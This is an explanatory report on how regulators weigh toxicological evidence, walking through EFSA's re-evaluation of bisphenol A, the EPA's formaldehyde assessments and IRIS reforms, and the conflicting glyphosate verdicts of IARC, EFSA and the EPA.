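None of this shows how much PFOA a person would need to absorb to be harmed. OHAT's reviewers do not lower their confidence in animal evidence for using high doses, since they consider human exposure only after identifying a hazard. Lam and colleagues tried to convert the mouse doses into equivalent levels in human blood but found too few data.

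## Bisphenol A and EFSA's three-step procedure

The IARC, OHAT and Navigation Guide methods all end with a category. A food regulator usually also needs to know how much of a chemical people can eat every day without harm. EFSA's 2017 guidance covers both kinds of question. Hardy and colleagues made it binding on every EFSA panel. Each panel must document what evidence it considered, how it weighed and integrated that evidence, and how probable the possible answers are, but it can choose its own method.

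In 2023 an EFSA panel assessed bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in hard plastics and the linings of food cans, and cut the safe daily intake 20,000-fold. The European Medicines Agency and Germany's risk assessment institute rejected the new limit.

### How the procedure works

A panel begins by framing the question, and often splits it into smaller ones. "Is BPA in food safe?" becomes a question about which effects BPA causes, another about the dose at which each begins, and a third about how much people consume. The panel answers the narrowest questions first and works upwards. It applies three steps wherever it has to combine evidence:

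1. Assemble the evidence: search for studies, select them and group them into lines of evidence. If time is short, the panel can concentrate on the most relevant and reliable studies, but it should keep a record of the rest so that it can later consider what difference they might have made.
2. Weigh the evidence for reliability and relevance. Hardy and colleagues treat both as forms of uncertainty. For reliability, the panel asks how different a result might be if the information behind it were correct. For relevance, it asks how uncertain the step from the study to the question would be even if the study were perfect.
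3. Integrate the evidence, taking account of consistency, which is the extent to which the contributions of different lines are compatible.

A panel can weigh and integrate evidence with methods ranging from expert discussion to statistical calculation, as long as its methods together cover every relevant aspect of reliability, relevance and consistency.

Suppose a panel wants to know the daily dose at which a solvent begins to damage the human liver, and it has two lines of evidence. All the figures below are invented.

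| | Studies of workers | Experiments on rats |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated harmful dose (mg per kg of body weight a day) | 2 | 10, after conversion to a human dose |
| Reliability | Exposure figures come from old job records and could be wrong by a factor of 5 | Doses are known but animals are few, so the result could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 |
| Relevance | Healthy adults only, which adds a factor of 1.5 | A different species, which adds a factor of 10 |
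| Combined uncertainty | A factor of 5.3 | A factor of 10.4 |
| Plausible range (95%) | 0.4 to 11 | 1 to 104 |
| Share of the weight | About two-thirds | About one-third |

Each combined factor is smaller than the product of the two above it, because two independent errors are seldom both extreme in the same direction. The two estimates differ fivefold, but their ranges overlap, so the panel can treat the lines of evidence as consistent. Weighting each line by its precision on a logarithmic scale gives a best estimate of 3.4 mg, with a range of 0.9 to 13 mg.

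The panel can now express the relative support for each possible answer as about a 4% chance that harm begins below 1 mg, a 67% chance that it begins between 1 and 5 mg, and a 29% chance that it begins above 5 mg. If the rat estimate had been 200 mg, the ranges would not have overlapped, and pooling them would have hidden a conflict that the panel needed to explain. The calculation assumes that the two lines of evidence share no source of error.

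EFSA's separate guidance on uncertainty defines the term as any limitation in knowledge that affects the range and probability of possible answers. The weight of evidence result is already expressed as a range of possible answers and their probabilities, so the uncertainty analysis can start from it and add whatever the three steps left out, such as studies the search missed or doubts about the method. In the example, the panel might widen its range to between 0.5 and 20 mg. Hardy and colleagues tell panels to report the whole range of answers that remain possible, unless decision-makers have agreed in advance how much support a single answer needs, because how much doubt to tolerate is a policy question.

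### Sorting the evidence on bisphenol A

EFSA expresses a safe limit as a tolerable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable harm. For BPA it set this at 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight in 2006, and at a temporary 4 micrograms in 2015. The European Commission then asked for a full re-evaluation, which Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues (2023) published as *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health*.

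The panel decided much of its method in advance. EFSA published a protocol in 2017, after a public consultation, and tested it on studies it had already appraised. Software sorted each study into one of three quality tiers by set rules. The first version of the rules put every animal study in either the top or the bottom tier, so the team revised them until they matched expert judgement in 43 of 47 test appraisals. Experts could still move a study to another tier if they gave a reason.

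The search covered studies published from 2013 to October 2018 and the results of CLARITY-BPA, a large US government research programme on rats. The panel sorted the findings into eight categories of health effect, such as immune, metabolic and reproductive, and divided these into clusters of related measurements. In the immune category, for example, the human studies formed one cluster, on asthma and allergy, and the animal studies formed five. The panel then rated how likely it was that BPA caused the effects in each cluster, on a scale that included "Very Likely", "Likely", "As Likely As Not" and "Not Likely".

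None of the human clusters reached "Likely", and asthma and allergy were "As Likely As Not". The panel considered that no human study had measured exposure to BPA properly, and many relied on a single urine sample. In animals, several effects on the immune system, brain and reproductive organs were "Likely", as was a rise in uric acid. The panel also judged it unlikely or very unlikely that BPA damages DNA directly, so it concluded that it could set a safe limit.

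Only effects rated "Likely" or "Very Likely" went forward to the dose calculation. Those rated "As Likely As Not" counted only in the uncertainty analysis. This rule gave an otherwise flexible procedure a fixed cut-off, much like the ones in IARC's table.

### From 4 micrograms to 0.2 nanograms

The effect that set the new limit was an increase in Th17 cells, immune cells that help defend the body against fungi and also take part in inflammation. Researchers had given BPA to mice during pregnancy and nursing, and found a higher percentage of these cells in the spleens of the offspring. The calculation went as follows:

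1. The panel fitted a curve to the mouse results, estimated the dose that would produce a chosen increase in the cells, and took the lower confidence limit of that dose to allow for statistical error. This was about 530 nanograms per kilogram a day.
2. It multiplied by 0.0155 to get the human dose that would lead to the same exposure in the blood, because people clear BPA more slowly than mice. The result was 8.2 nanograms.
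3. It divided by 50, made up of 2.5 for remaining differences between mice and people, 10 for differences among people, and 2 for uncertainty in the evidence. The result, 0.16, rounds to 0.2 nanograms.

The panel derived the extra factor of 2 from a structured elicitation of its members' judgements. The experts estimated the probability that some effect in animals that is relevant and harmful to people begins at a dose equivalent to less than 8.2 nanograms. Their average was between 57% and 73%, though individual answers varied more widely. The panel chose a factor large enough to bring the probability down to about 50%.

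Nearly all of the 20,000-fold fall came from basing the limit on a different effect. The 2015 limit was based on changes in the kidney weight of mice, and its critical dose of roughly 10 milligrams per kilogram a day was about 19,000 times the new one. The other changes in the calculation roughly cancelled out. The limit was also sensitive to details of the analysis. EFSA's 2021 draft used the same mouse finding as the final limit but proposed 0.04 nanograms, a fifth of the final figure, according to *EFSA Significantly Lowers Tolerable Daily Intake of BPA; BfR Disagrees*.

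Hardy and colleagues recommend checking how a conclusion changes when one line of evidence is left out. If the panel had dropped the Th17 result, the limit would have been at most about 1 nanogram, still several thousand times below the old one. Three other effects had critical doses no more than seven times higher than the Th17 effect's: a change in the ratio of egg follicles in the ovary, reduced sperm movement and the rise in uric acid.

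Average intakes in every age group exceeded the new limit by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and the panel concluded that BPA in food was a health concern for everyone. The intake figures dated from 2015 because the Commission had not asked for new ones, but the panel thought intakes were too far above the limit for the age of the figures to matter. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority (2023)* notes that the new limit would essentially ban BPA from food packaging. *Bisphenols, Toxic Elements, and Potentially Toxic Elements in Ready-to-Eat Fish and Meat* reports that in 2024 the Commission banned BPA from materials that touch food.

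### Where the agencies disagreed

EU law requires EFSA and the European Medicines Agency to resolve a scientific disagreement or explain it publicly in a joint document. They met in November 2022, failed to agree, and set out their positions in a report published by EMA (2023).

EMA accepted that BPA had raised the percentage of Th17 cells in mice and didn't dispute that newer studies had found the same effect at similar doses. It objected that nobody had shown the increase led to disease in animals or people. Toxicologists call a change like this an intermediate endpoint, as opposed to an apical endpoint such as asthma or infertility. EMA will base a limit on an intermediate endpoint only if the studies themselves contain direct evidence that the change lies on the causal path to the harm. It rejected the follicle and sperm results for similar reasons, noting that rodents can compensate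 for reduced sperm movement.

In EFSA's terms, this is a dispute about relevance. The Th17 evidence answers the question only when combined with evidence on whether such an increase makes people ill. The two lines of evidence are complementary, so however good the mouse data are, they cannot make up for weak evidence that the increase causes illness.

Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, the BfR, made the same objection. It added that the mice with more Th17 cells were healthy, and that it is unclear whether such an increase causes autoimmune disease in people or merely accompanies it. The BfR also cited the main CLARITY-BPA experiment, in which rats received BPA from the womb until the age of two. Researchers tested for more than 530 possible effects on the immune system and found no harm, even at 125 million times EFSA's new limit.

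EFSA correctly replied that the rat experiment had not looked at Th17 cells in mice, but this answers only part of the objection. If the increase in these cells mattered and also occurred in rats, the rats should have become ill. Faster excretion weakened the negative rat result for PFOA, but it cannot explain this one, because EFSA's own conversion factors imply that a rat has about ten times as much BPA in its blood as a mouse at the same dose. EFSA could still argue that the two species respond differently, or that healthy laboratory rats are poor models of autoimmune disease. Both arguments would also weaken the case for applying mouse results to people.

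Some of the BfR's criticisms concerned reliability. The mice in the key study lived in cages of polycarbonate, a plastic made from BPA, and ate feed that nobody had tested for BPA. They probably received more BPA than the researchers recorded. If the untreated mice lived in the same conditions, contamination cannot by itself explain the difference between the groups, so this criticism casts more doubt on the recorded dose than on the finding. An error in the dose would still matter a great deal because the limit depends directly on it.

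The BfR also disputed the conversion factor of 0.0155, objecting that EFSA had relied on a study that measured BPA in the blood of only one or two mice, for one hour instead of 24, while two better studies gave clearly different results. It estimated that this choice alone made the limit 10 to 100 times too low. One unreliable study among twenty in a meta-analysis might barely affect the answer, but an error in a conversion factor changes the limit by the same proportion, because the factor multiplies the whole result.

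Finally, the BfR complained that EFSA's date limits excluded relevant studies from before 2013 and after 2018. The BfR's own tolerable intake was 200 nanograms, 1,000 times EFSA's figure but a twentieth of the 2015 limit, so both agencies favoured a substantial cut. By EFSA's comparison, typical intakes were very roughly 20 to 200 nanograms, far above EFSA's limit but mostly within the BfR's.

### EFSA's defence of the intermediate effect

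EFSA mainly answered that a harmful effect need not be a disease. The World Health Organization's definition of an adverse effect, which EFSA uses, does not require an apical endpoint. EFSA agreed with EMA that an intermediate effect must have a causal link with harm, but held that the whole body of evidence can establish the link even if no single study follows the animals until they fall ill. It conceded that Th17 cells have no direct causal link with allergies that work through IgE antibodies, and instead cited evidence on inflammatory diseases such as psoriasis and some forms of asthma.

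Medical evidence partly supports this. Drugs that block the signals associated with Th17 cells work well against chronic inflammation of the body's linings, according to EFSA, though the evidence for internal organs is less clear. The BfR pointed out that drugs aimed at these cells had failed in several of the diseases linked to them. Both claims can be true, since the cells may drive some diseases and merely accompany others. A drug that relieves psoriasis by blocking the cells' signals shows that those signals help sustain the illness, but not that a modest rise in the cells would make a healthy person ill.

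EFSA also said that its experts had put a probability on the link during the uncertainty analysis. This follows the guidance and is better than simply asserting relevance. However, Lambré and colleagues acknowledged that they had not calculated an adjustment for using an intermediate effect in place of a disease, because they lacked both the data and specific guidance. They could not say how large an increase in Th17 cells causes disease, so the distance between the limit and harm remains unknown.

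EMA's weakest argument was that the BPA in Europeans' urine was far above what the new limit would produce, which it took as a further reason to doubt that such low concentrations matter. But people exceeding a limit is evidence against it only if the harm would have been noticed. Asthma and psoriasis are common and have many causes, so BPA could add to them without anyone noticing.

EMA and the BfR have the better case on the central point. The evidence makes harm plausible, but it does not support a limit as precise as 0.2 nanograms. In *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*, the German Research Foundation's commission on food safety proposes an experiment that could narrow the disagreement. It would repeat the Th17 study with higher doses as well, to see whether the cells increase further and whether the animals then develop disease. Researchers would also have to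 control for gut bacteria and infections, which affect the number of these cells.

### Flexibility against a fixed table

EFSA's procedure produced a tolerable intake, which a table like IARC's could not have done. It also let the panel use university experiments that didn't follow standard test guidelines. Such experiments are often the only ones that look for subtle effects at low doses. The panel's written record let critics identify the cages, the conversion factor and the missing link to disease as points to challenge.

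The drawback is that the procedure cannot settle a dispute over a judgement it leaves open. EMA and EFSA agreed that the mouse effect was real, followed their own guidelines, and concluded jointly that they could not reach agreement. EFSA's *Cases of potential scientific divergence* (2018) lists an earlier unresolved dispute over BPA, with the French agency ANSES in 2011. The agencies involved resolved the other three of its first four entries.

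A fixed rule on intermediate effects would have made the outcome more predictable, though not necessarily more accurate. EMA's requirement for direct evidence would have excluded the Th17 result, but it would also exclude early signs of real harm from other chemicals when nobody had yet traced those signs to a disease. A rule that accepted every intermediate effect could produce very low limits for substances that harm no one. Neither rule is obviously right for all chemicals, so EFSA has good reason to leave the choice open in its general guidance, as the EPA did with its definition.

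That reason is weaker within a single assessment. The BPA protocol had detailed rules for searching the literature and grading studies, but none for the most important judgement, which was deciding what evidence would link an intermediate effect to disease and what adjustment to make if the size of the link was unknown.

EFSA could also report a probability for each claim in its argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that EFSA and EMA are both 90% sure that BPA raises Th17 cells in mice at low doses. If EFSA thinks there is a 60% chance that the rise would also harm people, the probability that both claims are true is 54%. If EMA puts that chance at 5%, the result is 4.5%. The panel's overall figure of 57% to 73% combined doubts about the dose with doubts about relevance, and covered other effects besides Th17 cells. With separate figures, a reader who accepts the mouse result but doubts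 its relevance to people could adjust that one number and see how much the conclusion changes.

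## Formaldehyde and the reform of the EPA's IRIS programme

Unlike EFSA's panel on BPA, the EPA staff who assessed formaldehyde recorded so little of their method that outside reviewers could not tell how they had reached some of their conclusions. The EPA spent more than a decade reforming the IRIS programme to fix this, then took the work away from it in 2026.

That programme was the Integrated Risk Information System, or IRIS. Fotouhi (2026), the EPA's deputy administrator, recounts its history in a memorandum on its future. The EPA set it up in 1985 as an internal database so that its offices for air, water, waste and chemicals would use the same toxicity figures. Congress never authorised it in law. At first those offices wrote the entries and agency-wide groups agreed on them. In 1996 the EPA moved the work to its research office and added outside peer review and public comment.

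IRIS covers the first two of the four steps of risk assessment, hazard identification and dose-response. For a chemical that people breathe, it can produce two figures. The reference concentration is the level that people could probably breathe all their lives without appreciable harm. The unit risk is the extra chance of cancer from breathing one more unit of the chemical, such as one microgram per cubic metre of air, over a lifetime. The EPA's offices have based regulations on these figures, which are not themselves regulations.

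### What the 2011 committee found

Formaldehyde is a gas that manufacturers use in resins for plywood and other building materials. The human body also makes it, and exhaled breath probably contains a few parts per billion. In June 2010, after more than ten years of work, the EPA released a draft assessment of roughly 1,000 pages and asked the National Research Council to review it.

The committee agreed with the draft that formaldehyde causes cancers of the nose, nasal cavity and nasopharynx, the part of the throat behind the nose. Formaldehyde reacts with the first tissue it touches, rodents that breathed it developed nasal tumours, and studies of people also linked it to these cancers. The committee did not think the evidence was sufficient to conclude that it causes cancer in the rest of the airways.

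Leukaemia was harder to explain, because it starts in the bone marrow. The committee judged that formaldehyde was unlikely to reach the blood intact unless people inhaled enough to overwhelm the tissue that normally breaks it down. Parts of the draft assumed this, but other parts assumed that formaldehyde travelled through the body. The EPA had also found a causal link between formaldehyde and all cancers of the blood and lymph system, treating them as one group although they start in different cells and have different causes.

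The human studies were inconsistent, the animal data were weak and nobody had established a mechanism, so the conclusion depended heavily on how assessors weighed each kind of evidence. The committee found no clear framework for doing so. It concluded that the EPA's text did not support the agency's causal findings, which appeared to rest on "a subjective view of the overall data", but it did not conclude that formaldehyde is harmless to the bone marrow.

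The EPA had found the relevant studies and described them adequately. But it had not properly documented its search, judged studies by consistent criteria or explained how it combined them. For example, it selected a study of asthma in young children that had probably counted wheezing from infections as asthma. Other Council committees had reported similar problems with IRIS assessments over the previous decade.

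### The roadmap

The committee asked for six repairs to the draft. The EPA should cut the text, describe its search and selection criteria, put the studies in standard tables, evaluate the important ones in a uniform way, explain which studies it used for the calculations, and say which considerations, such as consistency, had carried weight. The committee did not want these repairs to wait for a wider reform. For future assessments, the National Research Council set out a longer "roadmap":

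1. Find the evidence with a standard protocol and a documented search. The committee's model was a review of a lung drug that showed how 3,153 articles had shrunk to 11.
2. Evaluate every study of a given type with the same template, and display the results in tables or graphs.
3. Weigh the evidence by applying the existing guidelines in a standard way, with uniform wording for its strength.
4. Select studies for the calculations by clear rules, and consider combining several estimates, since one study should rarely trump all the others.
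5. Calculate the values, justify the models and show how far the answer changes under other assumptions.

The third step is the least developed. The committee acknowledged that weighing evidence relies heavily on expert judgement and suggested that the EPA study how its experts weigh it. It did not say how much a rat study should count relative to a study of workers, and it considered detailed guidance beyond its task. The EPA could have followed the whole roadmap without settling that question, as EFSA did with intermediate effects.

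The committee thought reform was feasible because the EPA's air pollution staff had just reformed their own reviews in about two years. They had replaced compilations of studies, which sometimes ran to several thousand pages, with reviews that stated their methods and graded the evidence on each health effect on a five-level scale.

### A second committee and a different question

In June 2011 the National Toxicology Program upgraded formaldehyde from "reasonably anticipated" to "known" human carcinogen in its official list. Congress ordered an outside review, which the National Research Council published as *Review of the Formaldehyde Assessment in the National Toxicology Program 12th Report* (2014). The review committee agreed with the listing, then searched the literature up to November 2013 and made its own assessment.

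The programme's criteria left room for interpretation, so the committee defined "sufficient" human evidence itself. Its definition resembled IARC's but required consistent results from at least two strong or moderately strong studies with varied designs and populations. By this definition, it found that formaldehyde causes cancer of the nasopharynx, cancer of the nasal cavity and sinuses, and myeloid leukaemia.

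The leukaemia finding rested mainly on three strong studies, of factory workers, garment workers and people in the funeral trade. Apart from formaldehyde, these groups worked with very different chemicals, so no other single chemical could easily explain the excess leukaemia in all three. This is much like triangulation, but the studies were not fully independent. The factory and funeral studies both came from the National Cancer Institute and share seven authors, so a mistake in how that team estimated past exposures could have affected both.

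The two committees agreed that inhaled formaldehyde was unlikely to reach the marrow. The 2011 committee treated the lack of a known mechanism as a serious gap. The 2014 committee thought that formaldehyde might affect blood cells as they pass through tissue in the nose, and held that an unknown mechanism should not detract from the findings in people.

Their reports are compatible, because the 2011 committee asked whether the EPA's draft justified its conclusion and the 2014 committee asked whether the evidence did. The evidence can support a conclusion that a draft fails to justify. The rules also differed, since the National Toxicology Program can list a chemical as a "known" carcinogen on human evidence alone. The 2014 committee had newer studies, and it judged myeloid leukaemia separately. The National Toxicology Program stressed that its leukaemia finding covered only that type, whereas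 the EPA had grouped many cancers together. For reasons like these, the National Research Council warned readers against comparing the two reports directly.

The two committees probably did disagree somewhat. The 2011 committee saw inconsistency in the human studies, while the 2014 committee saw a consistent pattern in the larger ones with good exposure data. But the 2011 committee did no literature search and gave no verdict of its own on leukaemia, so it is wrong to cite its report as evidence that formaldehyde does not cause the disease.

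### Graded conclusions

Also in 2014, the Council committee that objected to the phrase "weight of evidence" recommended ways to integrate evidence in IRIS assessments. The EPA published a staff handbook for IRIS in 2022. The National Academies' *Review of EPA's 2022 Draft Formaldehyde Assessment* (2023), which followed the Council's 2011 review, explains how the EPA applied the handbook's terms. Assessors rate a stream of evidence "robust" if it gives a strong signal of an effect with very little uncertainty. The lower ratings are "moderate", "slight" and "indeterminate". Indeterminate evidence gives no usable signal either way. Assessors then state an overall conclusion, which ranges from "evidence demonstrates" through "evidence indicates" and "evidence suggests" to "inadequate".

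The EPA's 2022 draft reached these results for formaldehyde.

| Cancer | Studies of people | Animal studies | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasopharynx | Robust | Robust | Evidence demonstrates |
| Nasal cavity and sinuses | Robust | Moderate | Evidence demonstrates |
| Myeloid leukaemia | Robust | Indeterminate | Evidence demonstrates |
| Middle and lower throat | Slight | Slight | Evidence suggests |
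| Multiple myeloma | Slight | Indeterminate | Evidence suggests |
| Hodgkin lymphoma | Slight | Indeterminate | Evidence suggests |

In all six rows the conclusion follows the human evidence, much as it does in IARC's scheme when that evidence is sufficient. Myeloid leukaemia received the strongest conclusion without useful animal evidence or a known mechanism. Readers can now see that this conclusion depends on rating the human studies "robust", which they could not have worked out from the 2010 draft.

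That rating is open to challenge. The EPA had studies of ten populations, and most showed a higher risk of myeloid leukaemia by at least one measure of exposure. Researchers may measure exposure by its peak, average, duration or cumulative total, and a study that tries more measures has more chances to show an increase. However, three publications that the EPA rated "high confidence" found that risk rose significantly with exposure, and studies with better exposure data generally found larger effects. Several other studies found no significant trend.

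The EPA had completed a draft in 2017 but suspended work on it until 2021, and it wrote the 2022 version without the final handbook. The National Academies nevertheless found that the EPA had responded to the 2011 advice on searching for and evaluating studies, and that the evidence supported its conclusions on cancer. The 2014 committee and IARC had also concluded that formaldehyde causes leukaemia, although only a small majority of IARC's working group thought the human evidence was sufficient.

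The review panel also told the EPA to make sure that readers could find and follow the methods at each step (Adams, 2023, *Formaldehyde a carcinogen, panel says, but chemical group challenges findings*). The American Chemistry Council disputed the review. It had already sued the EPA and the National Academies in July 2023 over how they ran it (Chemical Processing, *EPA's Formaldehyde U-Turn Sparks Battle Over Science and Safety*). The EPA published the final assessment in August 2024, and the trade group said the assessment failed to meet scientific standards.

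### The proposal to drop the IRIS values

The EPA used the IRIS figures in its January 2025 evaluation of formaldehyde under the Toxic Substances Control Act. That December, under a new administration, it issued *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025), which proposes to stop using them. The EPA would instead set a level low enough to prevent short-term irritation of the eyes, nose and throat, and it argues that this would also protect people from cancer. It would no longer calculate cancer risk separately.

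The change matters most at low exposures. Suppose, with invented numbers and concentrations in micrograms per cubic metre, that the unit risk is 1 in 100,000 per microgram, that irritation begins at 100 micrograms, and that a million people breathe air containing 10 micrograms all their lives. The unit risk predicts 100 extra cancers, while the threshold approach predicts none.

The EPA gives scientific reasons for the change, and two of its advisory panels had criticised the IRIS figures. In 2024 its Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals said that the unit risk was "not supported by a proper holistic interpretation of the collected data", and many members thought the evidence overwhelmingly favoured a mechanism other than direct damage to genes. The mechanism usually proposed is that formaldehyde injures the lining of the nose, and the cells that multiply to repair it can become cancerous.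 If this mechanism dominates, preventing the injury should prevent the cancer.

Both panels also objected to the studies behind the reference concentration, some of which relied on questionnaires that participants filled in themselves. The EPA now prefers four experiments in which researchers controlled what volunteers breathed. It says its previous leadership directed staff to use the IRIS figures. The American Chemistry Council supports the proposal and says the January 2025 evaluation relied heavily on a programme whose transparency and methods had been questioned.

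The dispute is mostly about dose-response rather than hazard. The EPA still accepts that formaldehyde can cause cancer at high enough exposures over a long enough time, and that it poses an unreasonable risk to health.

The case for a threshold is respectable for nasal cancer. A European Commission scientific committee also concluded that formaldehyde causes cancer only above a threshold. In 2011 the National Research Council's committee urged the EPA to make additional calculations based on injury and repair, but it wanted the EPA to compare them with the existing ones. The new proposal instead drops the unit risk altogether. The case for a threshold is much weaker for leukaemia. Nobody knows how formaldehyde causes it, so there is little basis for saying that a level too low to irritate the nose is also too low to cause leukaemia.

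The EPA also plays down the 2023 review because that committee made no independent hazard assessment. This does limit what the review can prove, but it limits the 2011 report equally. The 2014 committee did make its own assessment, but only of hazard, so its work supports the EPA's finding on leukaemia but not any particular unit risk.

OEHHA (2026), California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment, objected that the IRIS assessment had passed through seven stages of review, including one by the National Academies, and that the revision was not based on new science. Without new science, the change comes from judgement, so the EPA needs to explain which judgements it changed and why. The revision could still be right, since the EPA could have misread the old studies in its original assessment. UCSF PRHE, a research programme on reproductive health at the University of California,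 San Francisco, says that the proposal would "severely underestimate" the risk to health.

The practical effects would vary by use. According to a summary by the consultancy ALL4, *U.S. EPA Seeks Public Comment on Updated Draft Formaldehyde Risk Calculation Memorandum*, the EPA would withdraw its finding of unreasonable risk to workers from short-term inhalation for several uses, including laboratory chemicals, recycling and some adhesives.

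When the EPA (2025) released the draft, it said the draft needed no further peer review because the proposal followed earlier reviewers' recommendations. This is a weak reason, because reviewers who recommend a method have not checked how the agency applied it, and in 2011 the worst problems lay in how the EPA had applied its own guidelines.

### Moving the work to the programme offices

The Office of Research and Development housed IRIS until February 2026, according to *EPA Directed a Shift Away from Using IRIS Values* (2026), by Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP). The EPA reorganised its research work, and on 27 April Fotouhi announced that the offices that write regulations should carry out all four steps of risk assessment themselves. He presented this as part of implementing Executive Order 14303.

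Fotouhi mainly argues that toxicity figures contain policy choices. Someone must decide how large a safety factor to use, which groups of people to protect and what shape to assume for the dose-response curve, and different laws may call for different answers. He adds that IRIS made a cautious choice at each step, so the final figure could be implausibly low, and that offices lost time reconciling its figures with their own legal duties. The pesticide and chemicals offices already did many of their own assessments.

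Fotouhi cites ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals and manufacturers use to sterilise medical equipment. Critics say that the IRIS value is at least 10,000 times lower than the level that occurs naturally in the body. The body's own supply may cause some cancers, but it is hard to believe that a tiny addition to it adds much risk. Fotouhi also cites the EPA's calculation in March 2026 that two of the choices behind the value had made it up to five times too low.

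The argument works better for dose-response than for hazard. An office that regulates workplaces and one that regulates drinking water may reasonably want different safety factors, but whether formaldehyde causes leukaemia does not depend on which law applies. Offices that answer that question separately may reach different answers from the same studies, which is the problem the EPA created IRIS to solve. Before 1996 the offices also wrote their own entries, but agency-wide groups had to agree on them. Fotouhi promises more coordination but does not require such agreement, and he neither withdraws the 2022 handbook nor tells the offices to use it.

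The existing assessments remain public, but Fotouhi told the offices to review past decisions that relied on them, and encouraged outside users, such as states, to do the same. Each office will decide how to publish its future hazard assessments. By 27 August 2026 the EPA's *Integrated Risk Information System* page carried a warning that the values are "not necessarily intended for use as regulatory levels".

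The formaldehyde proposal was still a draft after public comment closed on 2 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *EPA Draft Risk Calculation of Formaldehyde Marks Potential Shift in Regulatory Priorities*. The EPA is preparing a rule to control the risks of formaldehyde and says it will take the revised calculations into account.

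## Glyphosate: why IARC, EFSA and the EPA disagreed

Glyphosate is the best-known case of agencies giving different answers to the same hazard question. The active ingredient of Roundup and the world's most widely used weedkiller, it blocks an enzyme that plants need and mammals lack. In March 2015 a working group of 17 experts at IARC classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans" (Group 2A). That November EFSA called it "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans" (quoted by LexBlog). The EPA rated it "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" in its *Revised Glyphosate Issue Paper* (2017).

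The three bodies rated the evidence as follows. The cancer in dispute is non-Hodgkin lymphoma, which starts in cells of the immune system.

| | IARC, 2015 | EFSA, 2015 | EPA, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies of people | Limited: a positive association with non-Hodgkin lymphoma | Very limited evidence of an association, inconclusive on cause | Conflicting on non-Hodgkin lymphoma, so no conclusion |
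| Animal studies | Sufficient | No evidence of carcinogenicity | Tumours not related to treatment |
| Mechanistic evidence | Strong for DNA damage and oxidative stress | Unlikely to damage genes | No convincing evidence of mutations in animals that swallow it |
| Verdict | Probably carcinogenic | Unlikely to be a hazard | Not likely to be carcinogenic |

The human and animal ratings were enough to place glyphosate in Group 2A under IARC's table, as IARC toxicologist Kathryn Guyton told Scientific American for *Widely Used Herbicide Linked to Cancer*. IARC (2018) described the mechanistic evidence as independent support for that classification.

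### Company studies and published studies

IARC reviews only publicly available evidence. Regulators also receive the studies that manufacturers must submit to sell a pesticide, most of which are unpublished. The EPA said in reply to IARC that it had considered "a significantly more extensive and relevant dataset", according to KBIA's *Supreme Court overturns $1.25 million Roundup lawsuit* (2026).

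The extra data from long-term rodent studies did not all support the regulators' conclusions. IARC's working group knew of seven company studies from a review article, but declined to evaluate them because the article left out details such as survival and statistical methods. The four rat studies showed no significant increase in tumours, but two of the three mouse studies reported increases. In one, malignant lymphoma affected 10, 15, 16 and 19 of the 50 males in each group, in order of increasing dose. In the other, it affected 0, 1, 2 and 5 of 51 males, and lung cancer also increased.

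The choice of studies mattered far more for DNA damage. *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions* (Benbrook, 2019) counted the laboratory tests, or assays, that the two agencies cited. Benbrook is an agricultural economist who has testified for people suing Monsanto, Roundup's original maker, but anyone can check his counts against the agencies' tables.

| Substance tested | Company assays with a positive result | Published assays with a positive result |
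|---|---|---|
| Pure glyphosate | 1 of 52 (2%) | 35 of 52 (67%) |
| Formulated weedkillers | 0 of 43 | 49 of 65 (75%) |

IARC and the EPA judged largely different sets of evidence. IARC considered 118 assays in its main tables. The EPA cited 51 of these, but gave full weight to 27 and set aside the 24 that used formulated products. It also used 109 assays that IARC had not considered, 7 of which were positive.

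Company and published results differ partly because they come from different kinds of test. Of the 52 company assays on pure glyphosate, 23 looked for mutations in bacteria, and glyphosate tests negative for these whoever runs the assay. University researchers more often looked for direct damage to DNA, and 23 of their 27 results were positive. Companies ran only two such assays. If the companies had kept their own mix of tests but found positives at the published rate for each type, about 16 of their 52 assays, or 30%, would have been positive. By that estimate, the choice of test explains more than half of the gap between the 2% of company assays and 67% of published assays that were positive, though some of the published rates come from only two to six assays.

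The rest is harder to explain. Journals may prefer positive results, and university laboratories may use doses that poison cells and so damage DNA indirectly. Benbrook points out that company reports sometimes class a positive response as negative because the company judged the dose excessive or the route of exposure irrelevant to people. Each explanation has some merit. Without the raw data, outsiders can't tell how often companies had good reason to discount a result.

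### Pure glyphosate and formulated products

The glyphosate products that farmers spray also contain surfactants, chemicals that help glyphosate enter plant cells and can help it enter animal cells too. Benbrook cites work by the US National Toxicology Program in which such products killed human liver cells at concentrations 20 to 50 times lower than glyphosate alone did.

The EPA said its analysis of DNA damage focused on pure glyphosate, and it listed the assays on formulations in an appendix. IARC weighed the evidence on both pure glyphosate and formulations. It gave particular attention to studies of people in sprayed areas. One of these compared residents' blood cells before and after aerial spraying and found more chromosomal damage afterwards in three of four areas. A journal editorial quoted in FERN's *Untangling the cancer risks of glyphosate* describes the two agencies as studying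 different scenarios, residues of the pure substance in food and work with the formulated product, and calls both relevant.

This difference alone cannot explain the different verdicts. IARC rated the evidence of DNA damage strong for pure glyphosate as well as for formulations, and IARC (2016) notes that its rating of the animal evidence came from studies of the pure substance. In the human studies, everyone exposed had used formulated products, so every agency's human evidence concerned formulations.

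### Two statistical tests on the same mice

In a long-term rodent study, researchers typically feed groups of about 50 animals different doses of a chemical for up to two years and count the tumours. A pairwise test then compares one dosed group with the untreated controls, while a trend test uses all the groups to check whether tumours become more common as the dose rises.

The two can disagree. In a mouse study that the EPA reviewed in the 1980s, males ate food containing 0, 1,000, 5,000 or 30,000 parts per million of glyphosate. Kidney tumours appeared in 0 of 49, 0 of 49, 1 of 50 and 3 of 50 mice, respectively.

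The pairwise test of the top dose involves 99 mice, three of them with tumours. If glyphosate has no effect, the tumours fall among the mice at random, and the probability that all three fall in the dosed group is:

(50 × 49 × 48) ÷ (99 × 98 × 97) = 12.5%

That is well above the 5% at which researchers usually call a result statistically significant.

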